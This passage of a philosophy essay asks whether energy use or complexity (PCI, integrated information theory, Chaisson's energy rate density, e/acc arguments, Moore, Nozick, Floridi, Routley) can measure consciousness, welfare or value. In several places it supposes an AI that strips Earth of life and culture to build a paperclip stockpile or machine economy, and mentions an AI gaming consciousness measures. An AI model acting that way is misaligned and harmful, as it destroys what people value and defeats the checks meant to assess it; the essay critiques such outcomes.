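Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced a measure of that pattern, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). Researchers hold a magnetic coil against a person's head and send a brief pulse that makes the neurons beneath it fire. Electrodes on the scalp then record how the activity spreads. A single response is hard to distinguish from the brain's other activity, so researchers usually average more than a hundred responses, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026).

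A computer turns the recording into a grid in which each row is a place in the cortex and each column is a moment in the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse. It writes a 1 where the pulse clearly changed the activity and a 0 everywhere else. Then it compresses the grid and calculates

PCI = c × log₂ L ÷ (L × H)

where L is the number of cells in the grid and c is the number of different patterns that the compression program finds. H is the entropy of the 1s and 0s, which is 1 bit if they are equally common and lower if one is rare. Dividing by H stops a grid from scoring low merely because it contains few 1s. A completely random grid would score about 1.

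The score is low if the activity dies out near the coil. It is also low if one slow wave sweeps across the whole cortex, which makes the rows similar. A high score requires activity that spreads widely but differs from place to place. Random noise has the highest Kolmogorov complexity but does not raise the PCI much, because it differs from one pulse to the next and mostly averages out.

Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 people who could say whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious states without error. The unconscious states included deep sleep and anaesthesia with propofol or xenon. The conscious states included dreaming and anaesthesia with ketamine, under which people do not respond but may later describe vivid dreams,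 so an index based only on responsiveness would have misclassified these states.

The perfect score slightly overstates the measure's accuracy, because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people. The margin can also be narrow. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, healthy people who were awake scored between 0.32 and 0.64, while the unresponsive patients scored up to 0.30.

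A better test is to try the cut-off on new people. Casarotto and colleagues applied it to 38 minimally conscious patients, and 36 scored above it. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues used the same cut-off in Moscow and got the right result for 11 out of 12 (*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, 2020). Energy rate density has never passed a test like this, in which researchers set a threshold using cases they could check and then tried it on others.

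Results from vegetative patients are harder to interpret. Nine of the 43 in the 2016 study scored in the conscious range, as did four of the 11 in Moscow. They may have been conscious but unable to show it. Six months later, one of the four in Moscow had begun to show signs of awareness, and two had not improved. We can't tell from the index alone whether those two were aware or the test was wrong.

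PCI also seems better at indicating whether someone is conscious than how conscious they are. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour and those with simpler behaviour, although they compared only 12 patients. A score of 0.6 therefore may not mean twice as much consciousness as 0.3, or a life twice as rich.

### A thermodynamics of consciousness?

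*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to support the energy measures. It compares PCI with how far the brain is from thermodynamic equilibrium. For example, when a speck of dust floats in still water at equilibrium, how it jiggles on its own is enough to predict how it will respond to a small push. If an outside source of energy is driving the system, that prediction fails, and the size of the error indicates how far the system is from equilibrium.

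The researchers estimated this error by fitting computer models to recordings of spontaneous brain activity. They studied eight mice at three depths of anaesthesia, 15 healthy people awake and under anaesthesia, and 17 patients with brain injuries. The error was larger in conscious states, and in the healthy people it correlated with PCI at 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

If other groups confirm the result, doctors might be able to assess patients without a magnetic coil. But the result does not show that consciousness increases with energy flow. The researchers say they are measuring departures from equilibrium, not heat or work. A candle flame is also far from equilibrium, and few people think it is conscious.

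### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who helped develop PCI, also proposed a more ambitious theory called integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness is a kind of complexity, measured by a quantity called Φ (phi). According to IIT, a system is conscious if its Φ is large, and more conscious the larger its Φ is. If IIT were right, at least one measure of complexity would rise with consciousness in every possible system, including machines.

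The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who also worked on the coffee-cup simulation, gives a simplified definition in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist* (2014). Take a system whose parts change at each step in response to one another, and divide the parts into two groups, A and B. Set the parts in A at random, hold those in B fixed, and let the system run for one step. EI(A→B) is the number of bits by which B's new state varies as a result. Then

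Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

The system's Φ is the value for its weakest division, the one across which the least information passes after adjusting for the size of the smaller group. If two switches each copy the other's position at every step, Φ is 2 bits, because each switch completely determines what the other does next. If each switch keeps its own position instead, Φ is zero. A warehouse full of switches that keep their own positions could store vast amounts of information and still have a Φ of zero.

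Aaronson objects that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ. One of his examples is a circuit that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table, much as a CD player does to correct errors. Every output depends on every input, so the circuit can't be divided into parts that barely affect each other, and Φ can be as much as half of all the information in the system. He calculates that such a circuit with about 10¹⁴ parts would have a higher Φ than is plausible for a human brain, even though it would do nothing that anyone would call thinking.

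An even simpler example is a square grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Cutting a grid of n gates in half breaks about √n connections, so Φ is roughly proportional to √n, and a large enough grid would have a higher Φ than any brain. Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that Φ can be this high even if every gate stays at 0.

Tononi accepts that such a grid would be conscious. He argues that common sense is a poor guide, since people once thought it obvious that the Sun went around the Earth (Aaronson discusses this reply in *Giulio Tononi and Me*). Tononi would judge the theory by facts about the brain. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, yet removing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another, so its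 Φ should be low.

The cerebellum is a good counterexample to any measure that only counts parts. But Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that it isn't conscious, since it might have experiences that the rest of the brain can't report. Tononi relies on the common judgement that it has none, and Aaronson replies that the same kind of judgement should then count against the claim that a simple grid is conscious. This reply is convincing, because if we can't trust our judgement about simple grids, we have little reason to trust it about the cerebellum, and Tononi's theory loses some of its best evidence.

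Aaronson allows that a large Φ might be necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. That version of the theory would not imply that the grid is conscious, but a high Φ would no longer show that a system is conscious.

Even if Tononi's IIT were right, a system could be highly conscious without scoring high on energy rate density or Kolmogorov complexity. IIT, the theory that links consciousness most directly to complexity, implies that a grid that never changes can be highly conscious. Such a grid could in principle use almost no energy, and a short program could describe it, so it would score close to zero on both measures.

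Tononi also expects most electronic devices, including digital computers, to have a low Φ because engineers build them out of separate modules. Φ depends on how the hardware's parts affect one another, not on what the software does. A comment below Aaronson's *Integrated Information Theory* (2014) points out that a computer simulating a human brain would be conscious only if the computer itself had a large Φ. If an AI used all the Sun's light to run a trillion simulated people on ordinary chips, it might, according to IIT, create no conscious beings.

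In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) tested some of the theory's predictions about the brain against those of global workspace theory. Supporters of both theories helped to set the predictions in advance. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images.

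Both theories got some things right, but neither did well overall. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronized for as long as an image was visible, and the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, and they mostly did not find that either.

The experiment did not settle whether a grid could be conscious, because it tested where and when activity occurs in human brains. Nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, because even a system with 300 parts has about 10⁹⁰ possible divisions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. There are also many other theories to test. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* cites one count of more than 200.

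### Energy and human well-being

Researchers can study welfare on a much larger scale because governments keep records of energy use and health. According to Stanford News (2022), Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Human well-being and per capita energy use*, compared energy data for 140 countries from 1971 to 2018 with nine measures of well-being.

By most of these measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality and food supply, people's lives improved greatly as energy use rose from a low level. BloombergQuint's *World Doesn't Need More Energy to End Poverty, Study Says* reports that the gains levelled off before energy use reached the world average of 79 gigajoules per person per year. Cool Coalition's *How much energy powers a good life?* (2022) puts the levelling-off point at 75 gigajoules or less. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many richer countries could use less energy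 with little or no loss of health or happiness.

A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so 79 gigajoules a year is 2,500 watts. If the average person weighs 50 kilograms, that is 50 watts per kilogram, or 500,000 erg/s/g, which is Chaisson's figure for human society. The benefits of using more energy therefore seem to run out slightly below humanity's current score.

The table gives some other countries' energy use in the same units. The figures for Costa Rica and Iceland are from Visualizing Energy's *Does more energy use lead to greater life satisfaction?*, and the American figure is from Cool Coalition.

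| Country | Gigajoules per person per year | Watts per person | erg/s/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa Rica | 47 | 1,500 | 300,000 |
| World average | 79 | 2,500 | 500,000 |
| United States | 284 | 9,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Iceland | 672 | 21,300 | 4,300,000 |

People in Costa Rica and Iceland both rate their satisfaction with life above 7 out of 10, although Iceland uses 14 times as much energy per person. Much of Iceland's energy goes into smelting aluminium for export, which brings in money but doesn't heat homes.

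These results support part of Chaisson's claim that rising energy use has made human life better. Energy pumps clean water, keeps vaccines cold and lights hospitals, and dozens of countries still use less than 79 gigajoules per person. Energy probably caused some of the improvement, but comparisons between countries can't show how much, because countries that use more energy also tend to have more money, schools and doctors.

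The same results are evidence against treating every increase in energy use as progress. A society of constant size that went from 20 to 79 gigajoules per person would rise by about 0.06 on the Kardashev scale, and going from 79 to 284 would raise it by almost the same amount. The first increase could save many children's lives, while the second might achieve very little.

The data also raise a difficulty for the low-energy civilization. Its people use 600 watts each, or about 19 gigajoules a year, well below the level at which gains usually stop. With present technology, they would probably have shorter and harder lives than Costa Ricans do. The example depends on machines much more efficient than ours, which are possible, but no existing country shows that a society can flourish on so little energy.

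All nine measures are about people. Energy also heats and ventilates the sheds in which farmers raise billions of chickens. If those birds suffer, a country's total welfare might fall as its energy use rises, even while its citizens live longer.

### Why a good sign can fail in a new place

A meter reader could make a fair guess at how many people live in each house on an ordinary street from its electricity use. The same method would fail badly for a refrigerated warehouse, which uses as much power as hundreds of homes but has no residents. Electricity use is a sign of people only where people are the reason for using it. Checking more ordinary houses would make the meter reader more confident but would provide no evidence about warehouses.

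The research on energy has the same limitation. Stender and colleagues scanned only human brains, in which neurons use glucose to do roughly the same jobs. In every country that Jackson and colleagues studied, people used at least some of the energy to feed, warm and heal themselves. Neither condition holds in the expanding machine economy, which has no people, so energy use per person cannot be calculated there.

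PCI comes with similar assumptions. Its cut-off of 0.31 applies to a response lasting about a third of a second, recorded by electrodes on a human scalp after a magnetic pulse of a certain strength. A computer chip can go through hundreds of millions of steps in that time. To test an AI, researchers would have to decide which of its parts corresponded to the cortex, how strongly to disturb them and how long to record the response. Different choices could put the same machine above or below the cut-off.

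PCI could mislead us about whether a computer is conscious. *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* describes a computer model of the brain's large-scale activity. The model's PCI was higher in simulated wakefulness than in simulated deep sleep or anaesthesia, as it is in a real brain. But hardly anyone would conclude that the computer was conscious during simulated wakefulness. The index detected a pattern that accompanies consciousness in people, and a program can reproduce that pattern whether or not it has any experiences.

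Researchers could check the perturbational complexity index (PCI) against what people said they had experienced after they woke up. An AI's reports could not provide the same check, because the AI might only be copying what people write. If an AI tried to maximize any of these measures, that measure would become even less reliable.

Even a perfect test for consciousness would not measure welfare. Casarotto and colleagues grouped people by whether they were conscious, not by how they felt. Someone in severe pain or having a nightmare would presumably score above 0.31.

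Very low energy use is better evidence about consciousness than high energy use. A human brain that uses no energy is not aware of anything, and a heap of cold paperclips almost certainly isn't either. Even under IIT, the heap would not be conscious, because the clips, unlike the gates in Tononi's grid, do not switch one another on and off. Very low energy use is therefore a reasonable sign that the finished stockpile contains no conscious beings. But energy use does not help us choose between the low-energy civilization and the machine economy, because both have plenty of energy and only the civilization has anyone to benefit from it.

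## Can energy use or complexity be good in itself?

If energy use or complexity were good in itself, a high score would matter even if nobody benefited. Some people argue that the universe tends to produce systems that capture more energy, so we ought to want such systems. Others hold that an intricate, well-organized thing is good whether or not anyone ever sees it.

### From "is" to "ought"

Verdon bases his argument on the cosmic trend. In his interview with Hsu, he called e/acc a framework, built up from physics, for describing "what is good, what is moral". He thinks his critics hide bad assumptions in ordinary language, and that the only fundamental assumptions are the laws of physics.

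The philosopher David Hume described the problem with this kind of reasoning in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that writers on morality began with statements about what is the case and then, without warning, started saying what people ought to do. Hume asked for an explanation of the change, because "ought" adds something that the earlier statements did not contain.

A standard formula from decision theory makes the gap easy to see:

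expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Physics can help estimate how likely an outcome is, and might even show that some policy makes a star-powered civilization 90% likely, but it doesn't determine whether that outcome would be good. Similarly, a farmer may welcome a forecast of rain that dismays a couple planning an outdoor wedding, even though both understand it correctly. Hammond, who accepts e/acc's physics, writes for the Foundation for American Innovation that an accelerationist still needs "some conception of what we're accelerating to".

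Many philosophers reply that facts often give people reasons without anyone first stating a moral law. A child's peanut allergy, for example, is a reason not to give her peanuts. Followers of Hume would say that it is a reason only because of an unstated concern for the child. On either account, the allergy matters because peanuts would harm her.

A trend does not automatically give anyone a reason to further it. The Moon moves about 3.8 centimetres further from the Earth every year, in accordance with the laws of physics, and nobody has a reason to help push it. Someone who thinks that growth in captured energy is different has to point to something good about it, such as longer lives. The longer lives are then the reason to support the growth, and the trend itself adds no further reason.

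### Huxley and Moore on following evolution

Victorian writers had the same argument about evolution. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, who had defended Darwin for decades, denied that people should take nature as a moral example. Thieves and murderers, he said, follow nature as much as philanthropists do. He also warned against confusing the fittest with the best, since the fittest might be lichens and microscopic organisms if the northern hemisphere cooled enough. Huxley thought moral progress depended on "combating" the cosmic process, as a gardener keeps out weeds that would otherwise take over.

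Herbert Spencer, a popular philosopher of the time, was more willing to take guidance from evolution. He argued that as conduct evolves, it becomes less warlike and more cooperative, and gains "ethical sanction" as it does. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, replied that Spencer had shown only that cooperation was more evolved. Spencer still had to show that more evolved conduct is better, but he seemed hardly to notice this.

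When Spencer did address the question, he relied on pleasure. He said that more evolved conduct produces more life, and that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain. Moore pointed out that an argument from pleasure does not always favour more life. A thousand people with 50 units of pleasure each have 50,000 units in total, while ten thousand people with one unit each have 10,000. Anyone who cared only about pleasure would choose the smaller population, even if the larger one were more evolved.

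Moore thought evolution was relevant to ethics because it can show which aims are achievable and how to achieve them. It may also have brought improvement on the whole, but nobody can tell without first deciding what counts as better. Moore rejected only the view that we should go in evolution's direction "simply because it is the direction of evolution". He also mentioned the physicist John Tyndall, who advised people to "conform to the laws of matter". A bridge that stands and a bridge that collapses both conform to those laws, so the advice would not help an engineer choose a design.

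Moore suspected that such views appeal to people because of a double confusion. They respect the rise of higher forms of life because they think it is a law of nature, and they respect laws of nature because they think this welcome rise is one of them. He said the rise is in fact a temporary result of particular conditions. The same is true of growing complexity if Lineweaver is right that the universe's average complexity must eventually fall. Anyone who supported growing complexity merely because it was the trend would then have to support its decline.

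These criticisms were not new even in 1903. *Moore in the Middle* (Hurka 2003) quotes early reviewers who praised the criticisms for their clarity but called them "not altogether original". Someone who draws moral conclusions from thermodynamics today is therefore repeating a mistake that philosophers already knew well.

### Could goodness simply be captured energy?

A supporter could make the stronger claim that goodness is simply the capture of free energy, so no further argument is needed to connect the two. Moore's open-question argument is a reply to claims like this. If "good" meant "captures free energy", asking whether a civilization that captures a lot of free energy is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But people understand the question about the civilization and disagree about the answer.

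The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) describes an influential objection to Moore. "Water" and "H₂O" do not mean the same thing, yet scientists discovered that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property that is not part of the meaning of "good". Moore's defenders answer that "water" stands for whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which left a gap for chemists to fill. The defenders see no similar gap in the idea of goodness. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

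Goodness is not the same thing as captured energy. If it were, two civilizations that captured equal amounts of energy would have to be equally good, just as two glasses with equal amounts of H₂O must contain equal amounts of water. But the same amount of energy can run happy minds or tormented ones, so anyone who thinks the happy civilization is better has to reject the claim that goodness is captured energy.

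### Opposite advice from the same law

Energy inspired moral rules long before e/acc. Wilhelm Ostwald, a German chemist who won the Nobel Prize in 1909, proposed an "energetic imperative", which told people not to waste energy but to use it. *Culture and Energy Usage* lists him among early theorists who largely equated a society's growth and increasing complexity with progress. He judged cultures by a ratio:

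efficiency = useful energy ÷ energy taken in

Saving energy raises a society's score on this ratio but lowers it on the Kardashev scale.

The sociologist Max Weber reviewed Ostwald's book in 1909 and objected to Ostwald's attempt to turn the concepts of one natural science into a complete view of culture. Mikkelsen and Schwartz (1984) translated the review as *"Energetic" Theories of Culture*. Zazo Jiménez (2017), in *¿Teorías "energéticas" de la cultura?*, calls the review devastating, and Stewart, in *Sociology, Culture and Energy*, regards it as the main reason sociologists have largely ignored Ostwald.

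The change from hand looms to steam-powered mills could count as a decline by Ostwald's ratio. A good steam engine of the time turned perhaps a tenth of the energy in coal into work, while a weaver's muscles turn about a fifth of the energy in food into work. Whether the change was a decline depends on the price of cloth, the weavers' wages and how people wanted to live. Ostwald also had to decide which energy counted as "useful", a choice that physics does not determine.

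In *The Larger Cybernetics*, a talk from December 1970, the American physicist Lindsay proposed a "thermodynamic imperative" to "consume as much entropy as possible". He meant that people should create order around them while entropy rises elsewhere, as a refrigerator does. He urged this even though he called the struggle against the second law of thermodynamics "a war we cannot win". He thought the rule might deserve a place beside the Golden Rule, and he used it to defend rational thought and education.

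Verdon wants to go along with the universe, and Lindsay wants to resist it even though resistance will fail. Both would build a civilization, and both appeal to the second law of thermodynamics. But the law doesn't determine whether building one follows the universe or defies it, so each man's attitude is his own addition to the physics.

An AI that builds the finished stockpile would also satisfy Lindsay's rule, taken literally, because sorting scattered iron atoms into identical clips and chilling them lowers the entropy of the iron. Lindsay was thinking of science, philosophy and religion, but entropy does not measure what makes those valuable. One of his own calculations shows that the energy of an act can have little to do with its importance. A speaker's voice carries about a ten-thousandth of a watt, so at 1970 prices a person would have to talk for more than a thousand years to produce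 five cents' worth of energy. Yet, as Lindsay says, a single word can set off enormous events.

### Helping along the inevitable

Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that "you don't actually have the power to stop" it. He also advised a young person to find the work that would do most to help civilization climb the Kardashev scale. A climb that is certain would not need the young person's help. If it is uncertain, people can choose whether to continue it, and its direction so far doesn't establish whether they should.

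Verdon could reply that the climb is certain but could happen faster or slower, so a person's work might bring the next stage forward by a year. That would be worthwhile only if the next stage were good, so he would still need a reason for wanting it.

His slogan "accelerate or die" suggests a different answer, that progress will continue with or without us and those who hold back will disappear. This is practical advice for people who want to survive or pass on their ideas, and it may sometimes be sound, since a company that ignores a better technology may well go bankrupt. But it would be useless if acceleration led to the machine economy, because the people who helped build it would die along with those who opposed it.

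Verdon himself also undermines the claim of inevitability. He says that people who dwell on AI disasters make them more likely, because brains steer the world towards what they expect. If expectations can change the outcome, it is not inevitable, and people have to decide which future to aim for.

### Is pain only an estimate of survival?

Verdon has another argument that does not depend on a cosmic trend. He says that pain is a signal that you may be about to die. Heartbreak hurts because losing a partner reduces your chance of passing on your genes. Pleasure and pain are therefore estimates of how likely you are to persist, and like any estimate they can be wrong:

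feeling = true prospects + bias + noise

Verdon concludes that we should stop maximizing the estimate and maximize persistence itself. The reasoning works for a fuel gauge, because a driver wants fuel in the tank and doesn't care where the needle points.

Pain is useful as a signal, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. But people also mind pain that signals nothing, whereas drivers do not mind a false gauge reading for its own sake. Suppose a woman has an hour to live and no treatment can change that. If pain mattered only as an estimate of her prospects, there would be no point in giving her morphine, because it would not improve them.

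Persistence without experience is not obviously better than experience. Few people would choose 400 years in a dreamless coma over 40 more years of ordinary life. Most of us want to survive because of what we expect to do, feel and see, which suggests that persistence is a means to ends that include good experiences.

Verdon's argument also relies on the idea that a feeling's evolutionary origin shows what the feeling is for. Parental love evolved because it helped parents spread their genes, but a couple who adopt a baby are not mistaken about what love is for. Natural selection can explain why people have certain desires without showing what they should do about them.

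Even if it did, the instructions would not be to make civilization last. Selection favours genes that get copied, and a body may be disposable once it has copied them. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. If pain estimates anything, it estimates how well an animal's genes are doing. By that standard, the pain of farmed chickens is a false alarm, because people breed them by the billion and they outnumber every other kind of bird. But the success of its genes does not ease a chicken's pain when it breaks a leg. This standard would not favour the machine economy either, since that economy might contain no human genes.

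The argument could also undermine Verdon's own goal. He says that people want to pass on their genes because ancestors without that desire would have left no descendants. The wish to persist therefore has the same kind of origin as pleasure and pain. If that origin makes a value suspect, he should suspect persistence too; otherwise, he has lost his reason for ranking pleasure lower. He can still say that persistence is easier to measure than pleasure, but so is a civilization's weight, and that does not make weight valuable.

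### A beautiful world that nobody sees

The other way to defend complexity is to claim that some things are good even if no one ever experiences them. Henry Sidgwick, a leading moral philosopher of the generation before Moore, denied this. He thought no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings".

Moore answered by imagining two worlds that no person will ever see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if nothing better were possible, we would have a duty to make our own world more beautiful. He admitted that nobody is likely to face such a choice.

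The example is hard to judge because a reader who imagines the mountains is, in a way, looking at them, and the filth is disgusting to creatures with human eyes and noses. Later in the same book, Moore called the value of unseen beauty negligible compared with that of enjoying beauty. By 1912, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that everything good in itself involves consciousness.

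Even Moore's original view gives little reason to value the machine economy. A swarm of collectors around the Sun or a well-arranged stockpile might be beautiful, but it would have only the slight value that Moore gave to unseen beauty. The swarm would also look much the same if the AI used less power. The AI would have destroyed the Earth's rivers and forests to build the swarm, and these are the very things Moore put in his beautiful world.

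Moore's method gives a stronger reason to doubt that energy is good in itself. He tests whether a thing is good in itself by imagining a universe that contains nothing else. Hardly anyone would think that a universe containing only an electric heater, running forever at 10²⁶ watts, is better than an empty one. Moore also warns against treating something as good in itself because nothing good can exist without it, and energy is the clearest example of such a thing.

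A defender might say that energy is worthless by itself but adds value in combination with other things. Moore accepted that combinations can matter in this way. If two parts are worth *a* and *b* on their own, he thought the whole could be worth

*a* + *b* + *c*

where *c* comes from having the parts together. Someone admiring a real landscape is an example, since Moore thought this much better than the landscape alone plus the same admiration for an imaginary one. But *c* belongs to the whole, not to either part. An economy that kept the energy flow and removed the people who benefited from it would not keep any of the value of the combination.

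### Unity in diverse things

The American philosopher Robert Nozick came closer to treating complexity itself as valuable. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that a thing's intrinsic value is its degree of organic unity, or how well it unifies diverse material. A great painting unifies many shapes and colours, a scientific theory unifies many observations, and an animal unifies many organs. Moore also wrote about organic unities, but he used the term for wholes whose value differs from the total value of their parts.

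Nozick's standard avoids two faults of the simpler complexity measures. Under it, a cloud of random gas has little value because it has diversity but no unity, and the finished stockpile has little value because it is uniform. But the machine economy's organic unity could be very high if thousands of different kinds of machine worked together under one AI. It might be higher than that of the low-energy civilization, whose citizens argue, change their minds and pursue unrelated projects.

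A follower of Nozick could say that a conscious mind unifies memories, sights and plans more tightly than any factory unifies its machines. This would raise the civilization's value, but the machine economy would still have some value. The theory also has trouble with organized cruelty, because a secret police force with many specialized departments and one purpose is more unified than a disorganized one, and is worse for that reason.

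Philosophical Disquisitions (2021) calls Nozick's theory intriguing but his defence of it almost too sketchy to criticize. Nozick gives no unit for measuring organic unity, so nobody can calculate how much extra diversity would make up for a loss of unity. Without one, the theory can rank extreme cases like the stockpile, but it cannot settle a close comparison between a machine economy and a human society.

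### Information ethics

The philosopher Luciano Floridi goes further than Nozick and gives some value to everything that exists. His information ethics, set out most fully in *The Ethics of Information* (2013), treats people, trees, buildings and computer files as informational objects, each with at least a minimal claim to respect that stronger claims can override. Floridi calls the destruction or corruption of such objects "entropy", which is different from entropy in physics. Burning a library produces about as much physical entropy as burning an equal weight of blank paper, but it does far more of the damage that concerns him. He says that people should avoid causing, prevent and remove this damage, and help informational objects to flourish.

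By these rules, the AI that makes the stockpile does enormous harm. Each paperclip has some minimal worth, but the AI has destroyed every language, species and work of art on Earth to make them. The expanding machine economy destroys the same things but might then create a huge variety of new designs. If it grew in a lifeless galaxy and damaged nothing of interest, it would seem to count as an enrichment under Floridi's principles.

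Critics doubt that a paperclip has even a weak moral claim. Floridi can answer that such a minimal claim rarely affects what anyone should do. But if these claims add up, enough paperclips could outweigh humanity, the same problem that logical depth faces. He could deny that they add up, but then he would need another way to compare a rich collection of machines with a smaller society of people.

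### The last man and his factories

In a 1973 paper, *Is There a Need for a New, an Environmental, Ethic?*, the environmental philosopher Richard Routley (later Sylvan) argued that things can have value without human observers. He imagined the last man on Earth killing every animal and plant he can. Routley thought this would be wrong, even though no other person is left to harm. Because animals can suffer, the clearest version of the case involves only plants. If it would still be wrong to destroy the last forest, it seems that something can matter even if it has no experiences and nobody will ever miss it.

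But we may disapprove of the man because he enjoys destruction, not because the forest has value. We can test this by imagining that lightning burns down the same forest after he has died. Some people still feel that the world has lost something, while others no longer feel that anything is wrong.

Those who feel the loss have a reason to condemn an AI that strips a living planet, even if it waits until the last conscious creature is gone. That does not mean they should value what the AI builds. In another case from Routley's paper, which closely resembles the expanding machine economy, the last man is an industrialist who keeps extending a complex of automated factories. The factories make cars, sell them to a dummy buyer and recycle them immediately, all to increase production. Routley offered this as an example of objectionable conduct that conventional ethics would permit.

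A supporter of the machine economy could ask why a self-repairing factory should matter less than a tree. The factory might matter too if trees matter because they maintain themselves and can do well or badly, but not if they matter because they are wild and nobody made them. Routley's example cannot settle this, because its factories serve the wishes of a man who is still alive.

### Good for whom?

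Many philosophers reject all these forms of unexperienced value because they think a thing can be good only if it is good for someone. On this view, rust is bad for a car only because it is bad for the driver, and if there were no drivers, nothing would be lost when the car fell apart. The stockpile and the unconscious machine economy would likewise be worth the same, because neither contains anyone whose life could go better or worse.

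Moore would have said that this reverses the order of explanation. He thought that what is "good for" a person is simply something good located in that person's life, so being good for someone could not be a condition of all goodness. The disagreement may come down to whether the reader cares, on reflection, about the forest that burns after everyone has died.

Unlike the forest, the machine economy includes an AI with a goal. Someone who thinks that fulfilling a goal is good even if nobody feels it could say that things go well for the AI when production rises. But a thermostat also has a target, and nobody feels sorry for it when the room gets cold. The defender has to explain which goals matter and why. Sophistication alone seems a weak answer, because a chess program's plans are far more sophisticated than a hungry mouse's, yet we feel we should feed the mouse and feel no duty to help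 the program win.

The table compares what these views imply, leaving aside what the AI destroyed along the way.

| View | What is good in itself | Finished stockpile | Unconscious machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidgwick | pleasant experience | no value | no value |
| Moore in 1903 | mainly love and the enjoyment of beauty, slightly beauty itself | slight value if beautiful | slight value if beautiful |
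| Nozick | unity in diverse material | almost none | high if varied and well coordinated |
| Floridi | everything, but richer things more | minimal value per clip | possibly high if it keeps creating new things |
| Routley | the natural world, apart from its use to people | none | none, unless machines count as living things do |
| Unfelt goals | the fulfilment of any agent's goals | value if the AI reached its goal | value while production rises |

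Nozick, Floridi and the believer in unfelt goals could therefore value a world of unconscious machines, but none of them would use energy rate density to measure its value. Suppose the AI attached an electric heater to every machine and doubled the economy's power use without adding much mass. The economy's energy rate density would nearly double. But the economy would be no more beautiful or unified, it would contain hardly any new information, and the AI would be no closer to its goal.
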